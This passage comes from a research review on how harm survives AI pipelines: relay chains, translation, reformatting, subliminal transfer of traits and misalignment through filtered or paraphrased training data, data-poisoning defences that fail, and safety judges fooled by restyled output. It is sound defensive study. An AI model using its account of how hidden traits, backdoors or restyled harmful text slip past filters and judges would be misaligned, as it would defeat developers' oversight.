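The toxicity of a text after one rewrite did not always predict its toxicity after many. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's at the first step, but after nine steps Llama's was much less toxic than Mistral's. An operator who compared the two after one step could choose the model that produces more toxic text over a long chain.

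The rephrasing results are the most relevant to a pipeline. In the continuation task, each model passed on only what it had written, so the original text could disappear from the chain after the first step. A low score there shows that the models wrote inoffensive continuations, not that they removed harm from an existing text.

Even in the rephrasing chains, a low Detoxify score could mean that the rude words had gone but the insult remained. Perez and colleagues didn't have people check whether the final texts were still harmful. Detoxify would also be a poor measure of dangerous advice, which can be polite. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, plain paraphrases left bad advice as bad as before.

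Their result doesn't necessarily contradict the spread of hostility in Wang and colleagues' threads, because the models had different tasks. A model asked to rephrase an insult edits it, while a model playing a forum user replies to it. A text could therefore become less toxic with each rewrite and still provoke a hostile reply. To test this, a researcher could give the last text in each chain to a model taking part in a conversation, then compare its reply with one prompted by a rewritten friendly text.

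### What longer relays keep and lose

The models in the 2024 study are now old, and later work has tested newer ones without measuring toxicity. The closest successor is Ghafouri and Ferrara's *Lost Before Translation* (2026). They ran Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash in chains of 100 steps and repeated each chain 100 times. They instructed the model to share the important parts of a message with the next AI agent and, after the last step, to share the result with a human reader.

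One experiment used five posts about leaving a job and moving to Seattle, each expressing a different emotion. The angry post described a betrayal and a desire for retribution. A language model then judged which of the five emotions fitted each later version best:

| Original emotion | Still recognised after 100 steps | After the version for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
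| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Anger survived a hundred relays between models, but a single rewrite for a person removed it from about a third of the texts, most of which became hopeful. A tester who read only the versions for people would therefore underestimate how much anger the models had passed to one another. Judging by Wang and colleagues' threads, that could matter because later agents may respond to the anger even if no person ever sees it.

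These percentages may overstate how much anger was left, because the judge had to choose one of the five emotions and could count a mild complaint as anger if none of the others fitted better. In a separate experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara relayed posts that differed in how strongly they expressed emotion. The most intense post's rating fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale. The second most intense fell from 5.05 to 1.50, which left it less emotional than a post that had begun with only mild emotion.

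Anger also differs from toxicity, since a person can be furious about losing a job without insulting anyone. Still, these results suggest that relaying a message removes some negative emotions faster than others, so a single toxicity score could miss changes that affect how the next reader responds.

Relays also change how certain a text sounds. In a news article about library repairs, most expressions of doubt disappeared within a step or two, while the name of the city always survived. On average, 8.8 of the 26 tracked details remained at the end. The paraphraser in Waibl and colleagues' filter benchmark also removed hedges.

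Losing a hedge can matter more to a harmful claim than losing an insult. Suppose a colleague writes that Dana may have taken money from the tea fund, though nobody has checked the receipts. A summary that omits the doubt turns a suspicion into an accusation. But a summary could equally omit the accusation and keep only the fact that the office has a tea fund. In the library article, claims disappeared about as quickly as hedges.

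Repeated relaying can make tentative claims sound more certain and very certain claims less so. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain, and scored them from 0 to 10 for assertiveness. After repeated relaying, all ten scored near 4.4. A wild accusation might therefore come out sounding moderate, which could make it easier to believe.

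The researchers showed some of these texts to about 200 people for each kind of content. Participants rated the relayed versions as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered the facts in them less well. None of the texts was chosen for being harmful, so this is only indirect evidence about false accusations or dangerous advice. Still, it suggests that a text isn't necessarily safe because it has lost its abusive language, since the smoother version may also be more persuasive.

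The exact instructions can change the results of a chain. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes a repeat of an earlier experiment in which agents passed on a rumour. When the researchers removed an instruction to be accurate, the rumour drifted from its original meaning significantly faster. A summariser instructed to preserve the facts exactly may therefore keep more of a harmful claim than one asked for the important parts, and tests of one may not apply to the other.

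### Translation

Translation can remove harm, introduce it, or leave it intact in a form that a filter misses. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* cites 2023 research by Costa-jussà and colleagues as evidence that translation systems can introduce, amplify or obscure toxicity. Some of these errors occur when a system adds content that wasn't in the original.

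Newer systems may do this less. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes translation systems for 1,600 languages, reports that they and the systems it compares them with reliably preserve the toxicity of the source text. To measure added toxicity, the researchers had to allow for a classifier that gives higher scores in some languages than in others, even to harmless sentences. They subtracted the average score for harmless sentences in each language:

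Added toxicity = (translation score − average for its language) − (source score − average for its language)

The scores here are logits, which can be any positive or negative number instead of only 0 to 1. Suppose that harmless sentences average −4 in English and −2 in another language, and that an English sentence scores −3 and its translation −1. The raw score has risen by 2, but each sentence is 1 above the harmless average for its language, so the translation has added no toxicity.

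A translation counts as a failure only if the increase is large enough and the classifier gives the translated text more than a 20% probability of being toxic. The second condition prevents tiny changes in harmless text from causing false alarms, but it also means a translation could add a mild insult without counting as a failure.

If translation usually preserves toxicity, a harmful answer will normally still be harmful to someone who reads the translation. However, according to the survey, mixing languages or scripts, or writing a language in a different alphabet, can weaken detectors, so a filter that caught the English answer might miss a faithful translation.

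Translating into English can have the opposite effect. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, compared two ways to identify toxic posts in 17 languages. One classified each post in its original language, and the other translated it into English first and used an English classifier. The researchers measured how reliably each method scored toxic posts above harmless ones.

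Translating posts into English and using an English classifier worked better than using a classifier for the original language in 13 of 16 languages when the available original-language classifiers were trained on a different kind of text from the test posts. When a classifier was trained on the same kind of text, translation worked better in three of seven languages. So enough of the toxicity usually survived translation for an English classifier to detect it, and sometimes it was easier to detect than in the original language.

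The count of 13 slightly overstates the advantage of translation, because the researchers chose the best combination of translator and classifier for each language after seeing the results. When they used the same classifier throughout, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages. The benefit was larger for languages with more text available online and for better translations. Relying on this method would be risky for a language such as Amharic, where both the translator and the classifier may be weak.

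Language models with safety training sometimes refused to translate toxic posts. In a pipeline, such a refusal acts as an accidental filter. It may protect a reader from abuse, but it could also keep a moderator or victim from understanding a threat. Llama 3.1 refused to translate some posts, while a version trained further on translation refused none of the posts that human annotators checked. That training improved detection of toxic posts in languages with plenty of data but could worsen it in languages with little.

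These posts were all written by people. No published experiment appears to compare a judge's labels of harmful language model responses before and after translation. Human insults are a reasonable guide to insults written by a model, but we can learn little from them about long answers with dangerous instructions, where the harm may depend on a quantity or the order of the steps.

For that kind of text, factual errors matter more than tone. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) translated English documents into another language and back 100 times. When the documents were news articles, facts disappeared four to five times as fast through Thai as through French. Mistral-7B also lost facts faster than Llama-3.1-8B.

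In the original version of one article, a lorry driver was fined after his load fell and wrecked a passing car. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, a bus was fined instead. In the final version, a small car received compensation after an explosion. Similar errors in dangerous instructions might make them useless, or dangerous in a different way. In an accusation, they could shift the blame to somebody else.

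Most text will go through far fewer than a hundred round trips, and the lorry driver was still a lorry driver after the first one. Mohamed and colleagues found that choosing words less randomly and giving stricter instructions reduced the errors. They measured accuracy, not toxicity, so we can't tell from their results how often translation makes harmful text safe.

### Changing the format

Reformatting an answer can remove the context that made it acceptable, even if the facts stay the same. A history article might describe how a fraud worked, name its victims and explain how the police caught the culprits. A summariser that reduces the article to a list of steps could turn it into a guide to committing the fraud.

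Ghafouri and Ferrara measured a similar change in a harmless text. Their source described three views about how organisations should handle personal data, attributed each view to the people who held it, and contained no lists. After 100 relays, the texts averaged 1.13 numbered or bulleted structures each. Words that give instructions, such as "ensure" and "prioritize", rose from 1.13% to 3.08% of the text. On average, fewer than one of the three original views remained.

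The models weren't told to make lists or give advice. According to an automatic judge, they didn't become much more likely to favour one side, though such judges can be sensitive to style. So a system could turn a description into instructions without appearing to endorse them. The study didn't include dangerous descriptions, and safety training might make a model more careful with those.

None of the relay or translation studies converted harmful answers into different formats and tested them again. It would be fairly simple to put the same answers into paragraphs, lists, tables and JSON (a common format for passing data between programs), then compare the filter's verdict on each version with a judge's.

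## Do harmful traits survive when filtered and paraphrased outputs are used for training?

A model can acquire a trait by training on another model's output, even after researchers have filtered out the visible signs of the trait. Sometimes this happens even when a third model has paraphrased all the text. In most experiments the trait was a harmless preference, such as a liking for dolphins. Models also acquired harmful behaviour in some experiments, but the results vary widely with the models and the training method.

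In these tests, researchers give a model (the teacher) a known trait, often through a system prompt. The teacher then writes text unrelated to the trait. The researchers filter or paraphrase this text, train a second model (the student) on it, and ask the student questions that would reveal the trait. They do the same with a control student, which is trained on text from a teacher without the trait.

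### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025 and published their work in *Nature* in 2026. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the main experiment. A teacher model told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers discarded any output that referred to the trait. Student models trained on the remaining numbers named owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did.

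A model can acquire a trait of another model by training on its outputs, even when those outputs don't express the trait. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They trained student models on number sequences generated by misaligned teacher models, which behave in harmful ways that their developers wouldn't want. The students became misaligned too, even though a filter had removed numbers with negative associations.

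The effect seemed to require related models. According to *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), it nearly vanished when a Qwen student learned from GPT-4o's output. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises a theorem from the original work that helps explain why. If teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

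A simplified version of the argument is short. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change εd, where d is a direction in the space of all the weights. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about εJd, where the matrix J records how the output responds to each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights in proportion to εJᵀJd. The part of this step that points along d is proportional to

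dᵀ(εJᵀJd) = ε‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student further from the teacher along d, whatever the input is about. If the models are unrelated, the difference between their weights isn't small and the approximation fails. The argument also covers only a single step, so it doesn't guarantee that the trait will become noticeable in the student's answers.

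### When the biased model writes the paraphrases

Number sequences are unusual training data, so Gisler and colleagues tested whether a trait could pass through ordinary sentences whose meaning the teacher couldn't choose. They had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 1,000 factual sentences unrelated to animals. The teacher, a small OpenAI model called GPT-4.1 nano, then paraphrased each sentence 15 or 16 times under a system prompt that told it to love a particular animal. A control teacher paraphrased the same sentences without that prompt.

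A judge model scored each paraphrase's faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or below. They also removed refusals, comments on the task and words associated with the animal. When a second judge rechecked the accepted paraphrases for dolphins and eagles, it rejected about 2%. The researchers trained each student, another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, on 10,000 paraphrases. They then asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, repeating each question 200 times.

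The researchers also tried sentences that contradicted the trait. A teacher that loved dolphins had to paraphrase statements such as one calling dolphins vicious bullies. The table shows how much more often students of the biased teacher chose the animal than students of the control teacher:

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences against the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
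| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | Not tested |

Insults to dolphins therefore made the student like dolphins more when a dolphin-loving model had reworded them. Frequent mentions of the animal don't explain this, because the control teacher's students were trained on text that mentioned dolphins just as often and chose them 34.4% of the time, close to the untrained model's 31.8%. A few paraphrases had softened or reversed the insults, but manual inspection of those the second judge flagged found only seven for dolphins, or 0.3% of the accepted sample.

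The effects for dolphins and eagles are large enough to take seriously. Those for elephants and wolves are less certain, because the significance tests measure variation between questions rather than between repeated training runs. The wolf result (p = 0.026) would also not be significant after a standard correction for testing five animals. No human checked whether the paraphrases were faithful in general, so subtle differences in meaning may have preserved some of the preference.

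In this experiment, paraphrasing is the step that introduces the trait. The original sentences came from Claude, and having a control teacher reword them had no effect. Similarly, starting with clean documents doesn't protect a company if the model it uses to reword them for training data has an unwanted trait.

### When another model paraphrases the data

A developer who suspects that a dataset carries a hidden trait might have a trusted model paraphrase all of it. Draganov and colleagues tested this defence against deliberate tampering. A teacher model with a hidden favourable attitude to Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom wrote short answers to everyday instructions, which formed the datasets. They measured how often the student model named the teacher's favoured subject when asked for its favourite religion, leader or country. Students trained on clean answers almost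 never named that subject.

Draganov and colleagues count eleven defences, though one is really a control that removes a random 10% of the examples. Two compare word frequencies with those in other data. Two use a language model to look for suspicious examples, one without telling the model about the attack and the other with a full description of it. One has GPT-5.1-mini paraphrase every answer. Four look for unusual clusters in a numerical representation of the text, and the last is a classifier trained on known examples of the tampered data.

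The table gives the share of answers that named the subject, using data from a Gemma 3 teacher:

| Subject | Student | Random removal | Informed judge | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | GPT-4.1 | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Catholicism | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Reagan | GPT-4.1 | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Reagan | GPT-4.1 mini | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | GPT-4.1 | 33% | 22% | 8% |
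| Stalin | GPT-4.1 mini | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | GPT-4.1 | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| United Kingdom | GPT-4.1 mini | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Paraphrasing lowered the average from 58% to 36%. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions as marginal, which understates a fall from 78% to 24%. But the trait remained in every case, and it appeared to grow for the United Kingdom with GPT-4.1 mini. If each percentage comes from one answer to each of about 50 questions, as seems likely from the figures, that 16-point increase isn't strong evidence of a real change.

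The filters did worse, as neither the word-frequency filters nor the judges flagged more than 6% of the tampered examples, which was no better than their false alarm rate on clean data. The informed judge had caught every tampered example in several older attacks. Here, however, Draganov and colleagues had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, to remove answers with any detectable sentiment towards the subject, so the judge was checking text that it had already passed.

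The researchers tried the other five defences on GPT-4.1 mini. Only the trained classifier eliminated a trait, reducing mentions of Stalin to zero. It left Reagan at 56%, Catholicism at 34% and the United Kingdom at 36%, which is the same as random removal. A real defender couldn't normally train such a classifier, because training it requires examples of the tampering in advance.

Draganov and colleagues claim that nobody can filter out the tampering, even knowing exactly how it entered the data, but their evidence shows only that the defences they tested usually failed. The main datasets came entirely from the biased teacher and contained only very short answers. The researchers also didn't formally test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern.

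Some of the signal was readable in the text, so a student could learn an association with Britain from the wording itself. One answer that the informed judge removed from the British dataset listed things people forget for parties, including "bin liners", which the paraphraser changed to "trash bags". In another answer, the paraphraser changed "Oh, love, how dreadful" to "Oh, dear, that's awful", which still sounds rather British.

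### What passes from teacher to student?

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose a simple mechanism for the original effect. A model's internal activity at any point is a long list of numbers, and adding a fixed list to it, called a steering vector, can change the model's behaviour in a particular way. They argue that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector in the teacher, and that training the student on the teacher's output gives it a similar vector.

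They calculate the two vectors separately:

Teacher vector = average of (activity with the trait prompt − activity with a neutral prompt)

Student vector = average of (activity after training − activity before training)

The student's activity shifted steadily towards the teacher vector during training. With a control student, the similarity stayed at about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction. The researchers then added or removed each vector to see whether it caused the trait:

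| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the teacher vector while the teacher writes | The student acquires almost none of the trait |
| Add the teacher vector to a model with no trait prompt | The student still acquires the trait |
| Undo the change along the student vector after training | More than half of the trait disappears |
| Add the student vector to an untrained model | The model expresses the trait more often |

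These results are better evidence than the similarity alone, because a vector could resemble the teacher's without affecting behaviour. In the third result, part of the trait remained, so the vector isn't the whole explanation.

The account helps predict which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals and found that a preference was more likely to pass to the student if adding the teacher vector to an untrained model made that model name the animal. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector never had this effect, and training didn't transfer the preference.

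It also explains how a trait could get past a filter. Adding a vector for cats makes a model mention cats, but also changes its choice of numbers or wording in ways unrelated to cats. A filter removes the mentions of cats and leaves the other changes. A student model with the same weights can reproduce those changes by learning the vector, which also gives it the liking for cats. The same vector would change an unrelated model's outputs in different ways. Blank and colleagues found that vectors from OLMo, a model from another family, made number sequences written by Qwen harder to predict.

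*Phantom Transfer* fits this account less well. Its traits passed from a Gemma teacher to GPT-4.1, Llama and Qwen students. When Draganov and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect by applying a steering vector to the teacher, the student usually named the subject or something similar in under 20% of answers, even though the text expressed the attitude openly. They suggest that models from different families learn the same associations between wording and subjects, such as between "bin liners" and Britain. So the two effects may have different causes, though both can get past a filter.

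### Why some students hardly change

Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning only when they trained the student with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of adjustments to them. When they trained all the weights, none of three models acquired the trait. The algorithm for updating the weights also mattered. With plain gradient descent, a few very large updates outweighed the weak but consistent push towards the teacher vector.

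The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to LoRA. If that were right, a developer could avoid the problem by training all the weights instead of using LoRA. But the original experiments with GPT models used OpenAI's training service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service works, so outsiders can't tell whether those results fit the explanation.

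The effect also depends on the prompts in the training data. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, report that paraphrasing the prompts or mixing data from several teachers mostly suppresses it. Gisler and colleagues used the same prompts for teacher and student, and might have found weaker effects if the prompts had differed.

A student that doesn't change may still have learned from contaminated data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, trained two Llama 3 models on numbers from biased copies of themselves, and neither changed much. The researchers could nevertheless recover the teacher's preference from the numbers. They looked for the system prompt s that made the data most predictable. In theory, this should be the teacher's own prompt s*, because the average prediction error is

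Error(s) = constant + KL(s*, s)

Here KL measures how much the model's outputs differ between the two prompts. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the prompts produce identical probabilities.

The SALVE method first learns a string of numbers that predicts the data well when it replaces the system prompt. It then has the model put this string into words, one sentence at a time, and keeps the wordings that predict the data best. In the standard test with Qwen, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal.

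Since the preference was present in the Llama data, Hu, Koyejo and Potts suspected that the training method had failed to pass it on to the student. They added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt and, in a separate test, trained only the embedding matrix, which turns each token into numbers. With either change, the Llama models acquired the preference. Training only the embedding matrix doesn't use LoRA, so the effect can't be due only to LoRA. A developer who trained one student in the standard way and saw no change might wrongly conclude that the data were safe for any other training run.

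### Finding the responsible examples

Data attribution aims to identify which training examples caused a behaviour. A simple version calculates how one example would change the model's weights, then compares this with the change that would make the model name the target animal. If the two changes are in a similar direction, the example gets a high score. The method doesn't use the meaning of the text, so in principle it can find examples that a content filter would miss.

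In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three versions on three small models, with three animals each. In the best case, a Qwen model with a preference for dogs, the 30% of examples with the highest scores produced the whole effect. Keeping only low-scoring examples made the preference weaker than in the untrained model. The same method separated the examples much less well for elephants.

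The researchers trained students on the top-scoring and bottom-scoring tenths of the data. They rated the method on a scale where 1 means these students differed as much as a fully trained student differs from an untrained one, and 0 means they didn't differ. The best version, EK-FAC, scored between 0.25 and 1.30 when it selected individual tokens. When it selected whole examples, its score was indistinguishable from zero for three of the nine combinations of model and animal. The other two versions did worse.

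Whole examples are probably harder to rank because the signal is sparse. Schrodi and colleagues found that the signal is mainly in the 5% to 18% of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have chosen a different token. Training only on the other tokens largely removes the effect. But finding the tokens that carry the signal requires several teachers with other preferences, which someone checking a suspicious dataset wouldn't have. EK-FAC doesn't require these teachers, but it still needs examples of the unwanted behaviour, so it can't search for a trait nobody has thought of.

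Egan and colleagues designed a method for unknown traits. They assume that a single teacher has produced several datasets for different tasks. They train a separate copy of the same model on each one and compare the changes in the weights. A hidden trait should appear in all these changes to about the same degree, while useful skills should vary from task to task. The method divides the average change by its variation:

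Estimated trait direction ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

Δ̄ is the average change in the weights, and S measures how much the changes vary across datasets. Suppose three training runs move the model by 0.95, 1.1 and 0.95 along a trait direction and by 1, 5 and 9 along a direction for coding skill. The averages are 1 for the trait and 5 for coding, so the average change points mostly towards coding. The variances are 0.005 and about 10.7. Dividing each average by its variance gives 200 for the trait and about 0.5 for coding, so the result points mostly towards the trait.

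In tests with animal preferences, exaggerating the estimated direction made the model mention the animal in answers about other subjects, which revealed the trait. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with little loss of performance. However, the method always returns a direction, even if no trait exists, so a person has to interpret the result. It also identifies a change in the weights, not the training examples that caused it, so a developer could repair the model and still not know which data to delete.

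SALVE doesn't require anyone to name the trait in advance either. When Hu, Koyejo and Potts diluted the biased numbers with unrelated ones, the recovered prompts began to name the animal at about the same dilution at which the student's behaviour began to change. SALVE was less reliable when they had created the teacher's preference with a steering vector instead of a prompt. For such teachers, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that the weight changes suggested by the data correlate with the steering vector. This correlation might eventually help with audits.

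Developers can also question the student after training. Draganov and colleagues asked student models directly about their preferences, and a judge flagged 100% of the evaluations as suspicious, compared with 30% for a clean model. This questioning was much less effective when the preference appeared only in response to a trigger phrase.

### Harmless preferences and harmful traits

A trait can survive in text that is itself harmless. In the dolphin experiment, a reworded sentence about a software update is harmless to read. A judge would label every such text harmless from the start, so h₀ would be zero and the survival rate hₖ / h₀ would be undefined. If the trait causes harm, it does so through what the student model writes later. The clean-looking summaries of hostile conversations had a similar delayed effect, though without any training.

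Most of the traits above are harmless in themselves. Animal preferences are easy to measure, and researchers can study them without creating a dangerous model. Draganov and colleagues chose favourable attitudes to countries and public figures as a stand-in for a model that secretly serves someone's interests. None of these results shows that a tendency to give dangerous advice would pass through paraphrased text as easily as a preference for dolphins. Even for animal preferences, the strength of the effect varied widely from one animal to another.

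Other experiments used plainly harmful traits. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained teacher models to give harmful responses about medicine, finance or sport, then used them to train student models on benign prompts. The students became misaligned under three training methods. In one method, the student wrote all the text and the teacher only supplied the probability that it would have chosen each token. This transmitted misalignment more strongly than training on text written by the teacher. Filtering the teacher's text could not have prevented this, because the student never trained on any of it.

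For a given teacher, the choice of training data changed how much misalignment the student acquired, but the teacher determined where that misalignment was strongest. For example, a teacher misaligned on tutoring would tend to affect the student's tutoring more than its summaries, even on other subjects.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor (behaviour that appears only after a trigger) and a tendency to hack when the model acts as an agent both transferred. It describes these results as proof that such transfer is possible, but warns that the effect is sensitive to the exact set-up.

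A filter can itself introduce a harmful trait if it selects the wrong texts. Hu, Koyejo and Potts trained student models on 25,000 pairs of responses selected from 740,000 in a public dataset. A model with a sycophantic or malicious system prompt had influenced which pairs were kept, but it hadn't written any of them. All five students, including four unrelated to the selecting model, became more sycophantic or misaligned than students trained on a random selection. For almost every student, at least one of three SALVE runs recovered a prompt that pointed to the trait.

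Good behaviour can also pass between models. Askin and colleagues found they could restore a misaligned model by training it on ordinary good answers from almost any combination of subject and task, or by using a well-behaved teacher.

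## How far can the measurements be trusted?

Every survival rate depends on the judge that labels the texts. Models did much of the judging in the experiments above, and the two that Park tested agreed with annotators about individual rewrites no more often than if they had given every rewrite the same label. A tester therefore needs to know the judge's error rate and whether processing the text changes it.

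### The same answers in another style

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 model responses, half of them harmful, and had another model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a formal news item and a story. New human labels matched the original ones for at least 99% of the texts in each style, so the rewriting rarely changed whether a text was harmful. Four automatic judges then labelled every version. One comes with HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and the other three are safety classifiers.

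| Judge | Harmful responses missed | Missed when written as stories | Apparent survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 12% | 36% | 73% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 102% |

The last column shows the number of harmful texts the judge flagged after the rewrite, divided by the number it flagged before. HarmBench's judge flagged 44 of the 50 harmful originals but only 32 of the stories, which gives 73%. A tester who relied on this judge would conclude that turning the responses into stories had removed the harm from more than a quarter of them, although according to the human labels it had removed the harm from none.

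With only 50 harmful responses, some of these changes could be due to chance. WildGuard missed five more stories than originals, and a difference that small has a p-value of at least 0.06 under McNemar's test. The 12 extra misses by HarmBench's judge are much harder to explain as chance (p is at most 0.02).

A tester can't correct for this by assuming that every rewrite makes harm harder to detect. All four judges were slightly more accurate on the bulleted lists than on the originals. Rewriting the originals as news items doubled the miss rate of HarmBench's judge, from 12% to 24%, but made little difference to the other three.

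Even a change in tone can alter a judge's verdict. *Style Over Substance* (2026) tested this by changing the tone of replies while keeping their content the same. To account for random variation, it also measured how often each judge changed its verdict when given exactly the same reply twice. Some judges, including a safety classifier already in use, changed their verdicts far more often when the tone changed than when the reply was repeated.

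When a response is a translation, a judge may assess the task instead of the text. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tests seven judges on Chinese responses. In one case, a model faithfully translated a harmful health claim without adding a warning. One judge apparently treated this as an ordinary translation job and passed it, while another flagged it for the meaning of the translated text. A tester who used the first judge after a translation stage might wrongly conclude that translation makes almost any output safe.

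### How the judge's instructions change the result

A model's verdict on whether the same text is harmful depends on how the tester words the instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote twelve versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to judge the same set of responses, which six models had written to HarmBench's 400 requests. Depending on the version, it labelled between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful.

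Most of the variation came from wording. Some versions asked for a verdict on each claim in the response and others for an overall verdict, and some told the judge that it was an expert. But versions alike in both respects still differed by up to 20 percentage points. If a tester used the strictest version before a stage and the most lenient one after it, DeepSeek's responses would appear to have a survival rate of 35% even if the stage had left them unchanged.

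The problem is probably smaller for the kinds of harm that matter most here. A quarter of the requests concerned copyright, and the harmful rate for those varied by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points for any other category. Averaged over the six models, the overall rate ranged from about 6% to 18%, and copyright could account for about 10 points of that 12-point range. People can reasonably disagree about whether a close paraphrase of a song is harmful, so it isn't surprising that the wording mattered there.

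The judge found no harmful responses to the harassment requests under any version, so the experiment can't show how consistently the judge would treat abusive text.

DeepSeek had the highest harmful rate under all twelve versions of the judge's instructions, but the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the version used. A large difference between two pipelines would probably remain if the instructions changed, but a small one might not. Zhang had no human labels, so the results don't show which version is the most accurate.

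### Responses that most judges get wrong

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automatic judges with human labels for 6,642 responses to harmful requests, most of which came from jailbreak attempts. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four judges were right only slightly more often than chance.

This result exaggerates how badly the judges would do on ordinary output, because people labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This excluded most refusals, which are easy to judge. But flagged responses make up a reported harmful rate, and people considered 5,205 of these 6,642 (78%) harmless. StrongREJECT's usual rate of wrong flags isn't 78%, because some of the attacks made thousands of attempts at one request, which gave it many chances to make a mistake.

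Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. When all the other judges had mislabelled a response, the remaining judge also did much worse than usual. Adding more filters likewise helps less when they miss the same outputs.

Newer judges can wrongly flag fewer harmless responses than older ones but still miss harmful ones. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) reports tests on 200 responses scored by Jev, the model that Cognetti and Krishnamachari used as a filter. Where Jev was unsure, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 of 9 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 26% of the harmless ones, while the older GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 58%. People also found ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently scored as safe. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and missed the other nine.

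Ten responses are too few to estimate a miss rate, and the two annotators disagreed about 29 of the 200, so the labels on some of the ten may be debatable. Still, a more capable model may not catch everything an older one missed.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) concludes that models are better at identifying explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Its experiments had no human labels and measured only the judges' consistency. If that conclusion is right, judges may be least reliable after a stage that removes abusive wording but leaves bad advice in place.

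### Text that looks harmful and text that someone could use

A judge can also count a response as harmful when it would be useless to a criminal. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts responses to harmful requests into five categories: refusals, irrelevant answers, answers too vague to use, incorrect answers and successful ones. Its grading system, FJAR, gives a model the request, the response and a list of what a full answer should cover.

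The researchers tried five jailbreaks on four models, with 200 requests each. The average share of attempts that each grader counted as successful was:

| Grader | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 2.0% |
| FJAR | 9.7% |
| Human annotators | 11.1% |
| FJAR without the reference | 18.5% |
| StrongREJECT | 21.1% |
| HarmBench's judge | 35.9% |
| GPT-4 | 38.6% |

GPT-4 counted more than three times as many successes as the human annotators. GPT-4 also judged the responses in Xin and colleagues' experiments with filters, so some of the responses they counted as harmful may have been useless. Giving FJAR the reference roughly halved its reported success rate, bringing that rate much closer to the human figure.

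Part of the gap arises because the graders measured different things. GPT-4 rated how harmful a response was, while FJAR checked whether it would achieve the request's goal. An operator might reasonably want to block a vague but enthusiastic answer about attacking someone, even though it contains no usable plan. The table also compares only averages, which can match even when two graders disagree about individual responses.

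The definition of harm can determine whether a stage appears to remove it. Suppose a model explains how to break into a particular kind of safe, and a translation stage garbles the order of the steps. A judge that checks for harmful subject matter would probably still flag the translation, but one that compares it with a reference answer could mark it as incorrect.

Human labels aren't enough on their own, because they depend on how harm is defined. The annotators in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if it tried to comply with a harmful request, even if the instructions would fail. The instructions for the safe survive translation under that rule but not under Liu and colleagues' rule. The first rule is suitable for testing whether a model refuses, and the second for testing whether a reader could do any damage.

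If a reference covers only one way of opening a safe, the judge may mark another working method as incorrect. A reference is also little help in judging insults and threats, which can hurt people without being accurate.

### One wording and one attempt

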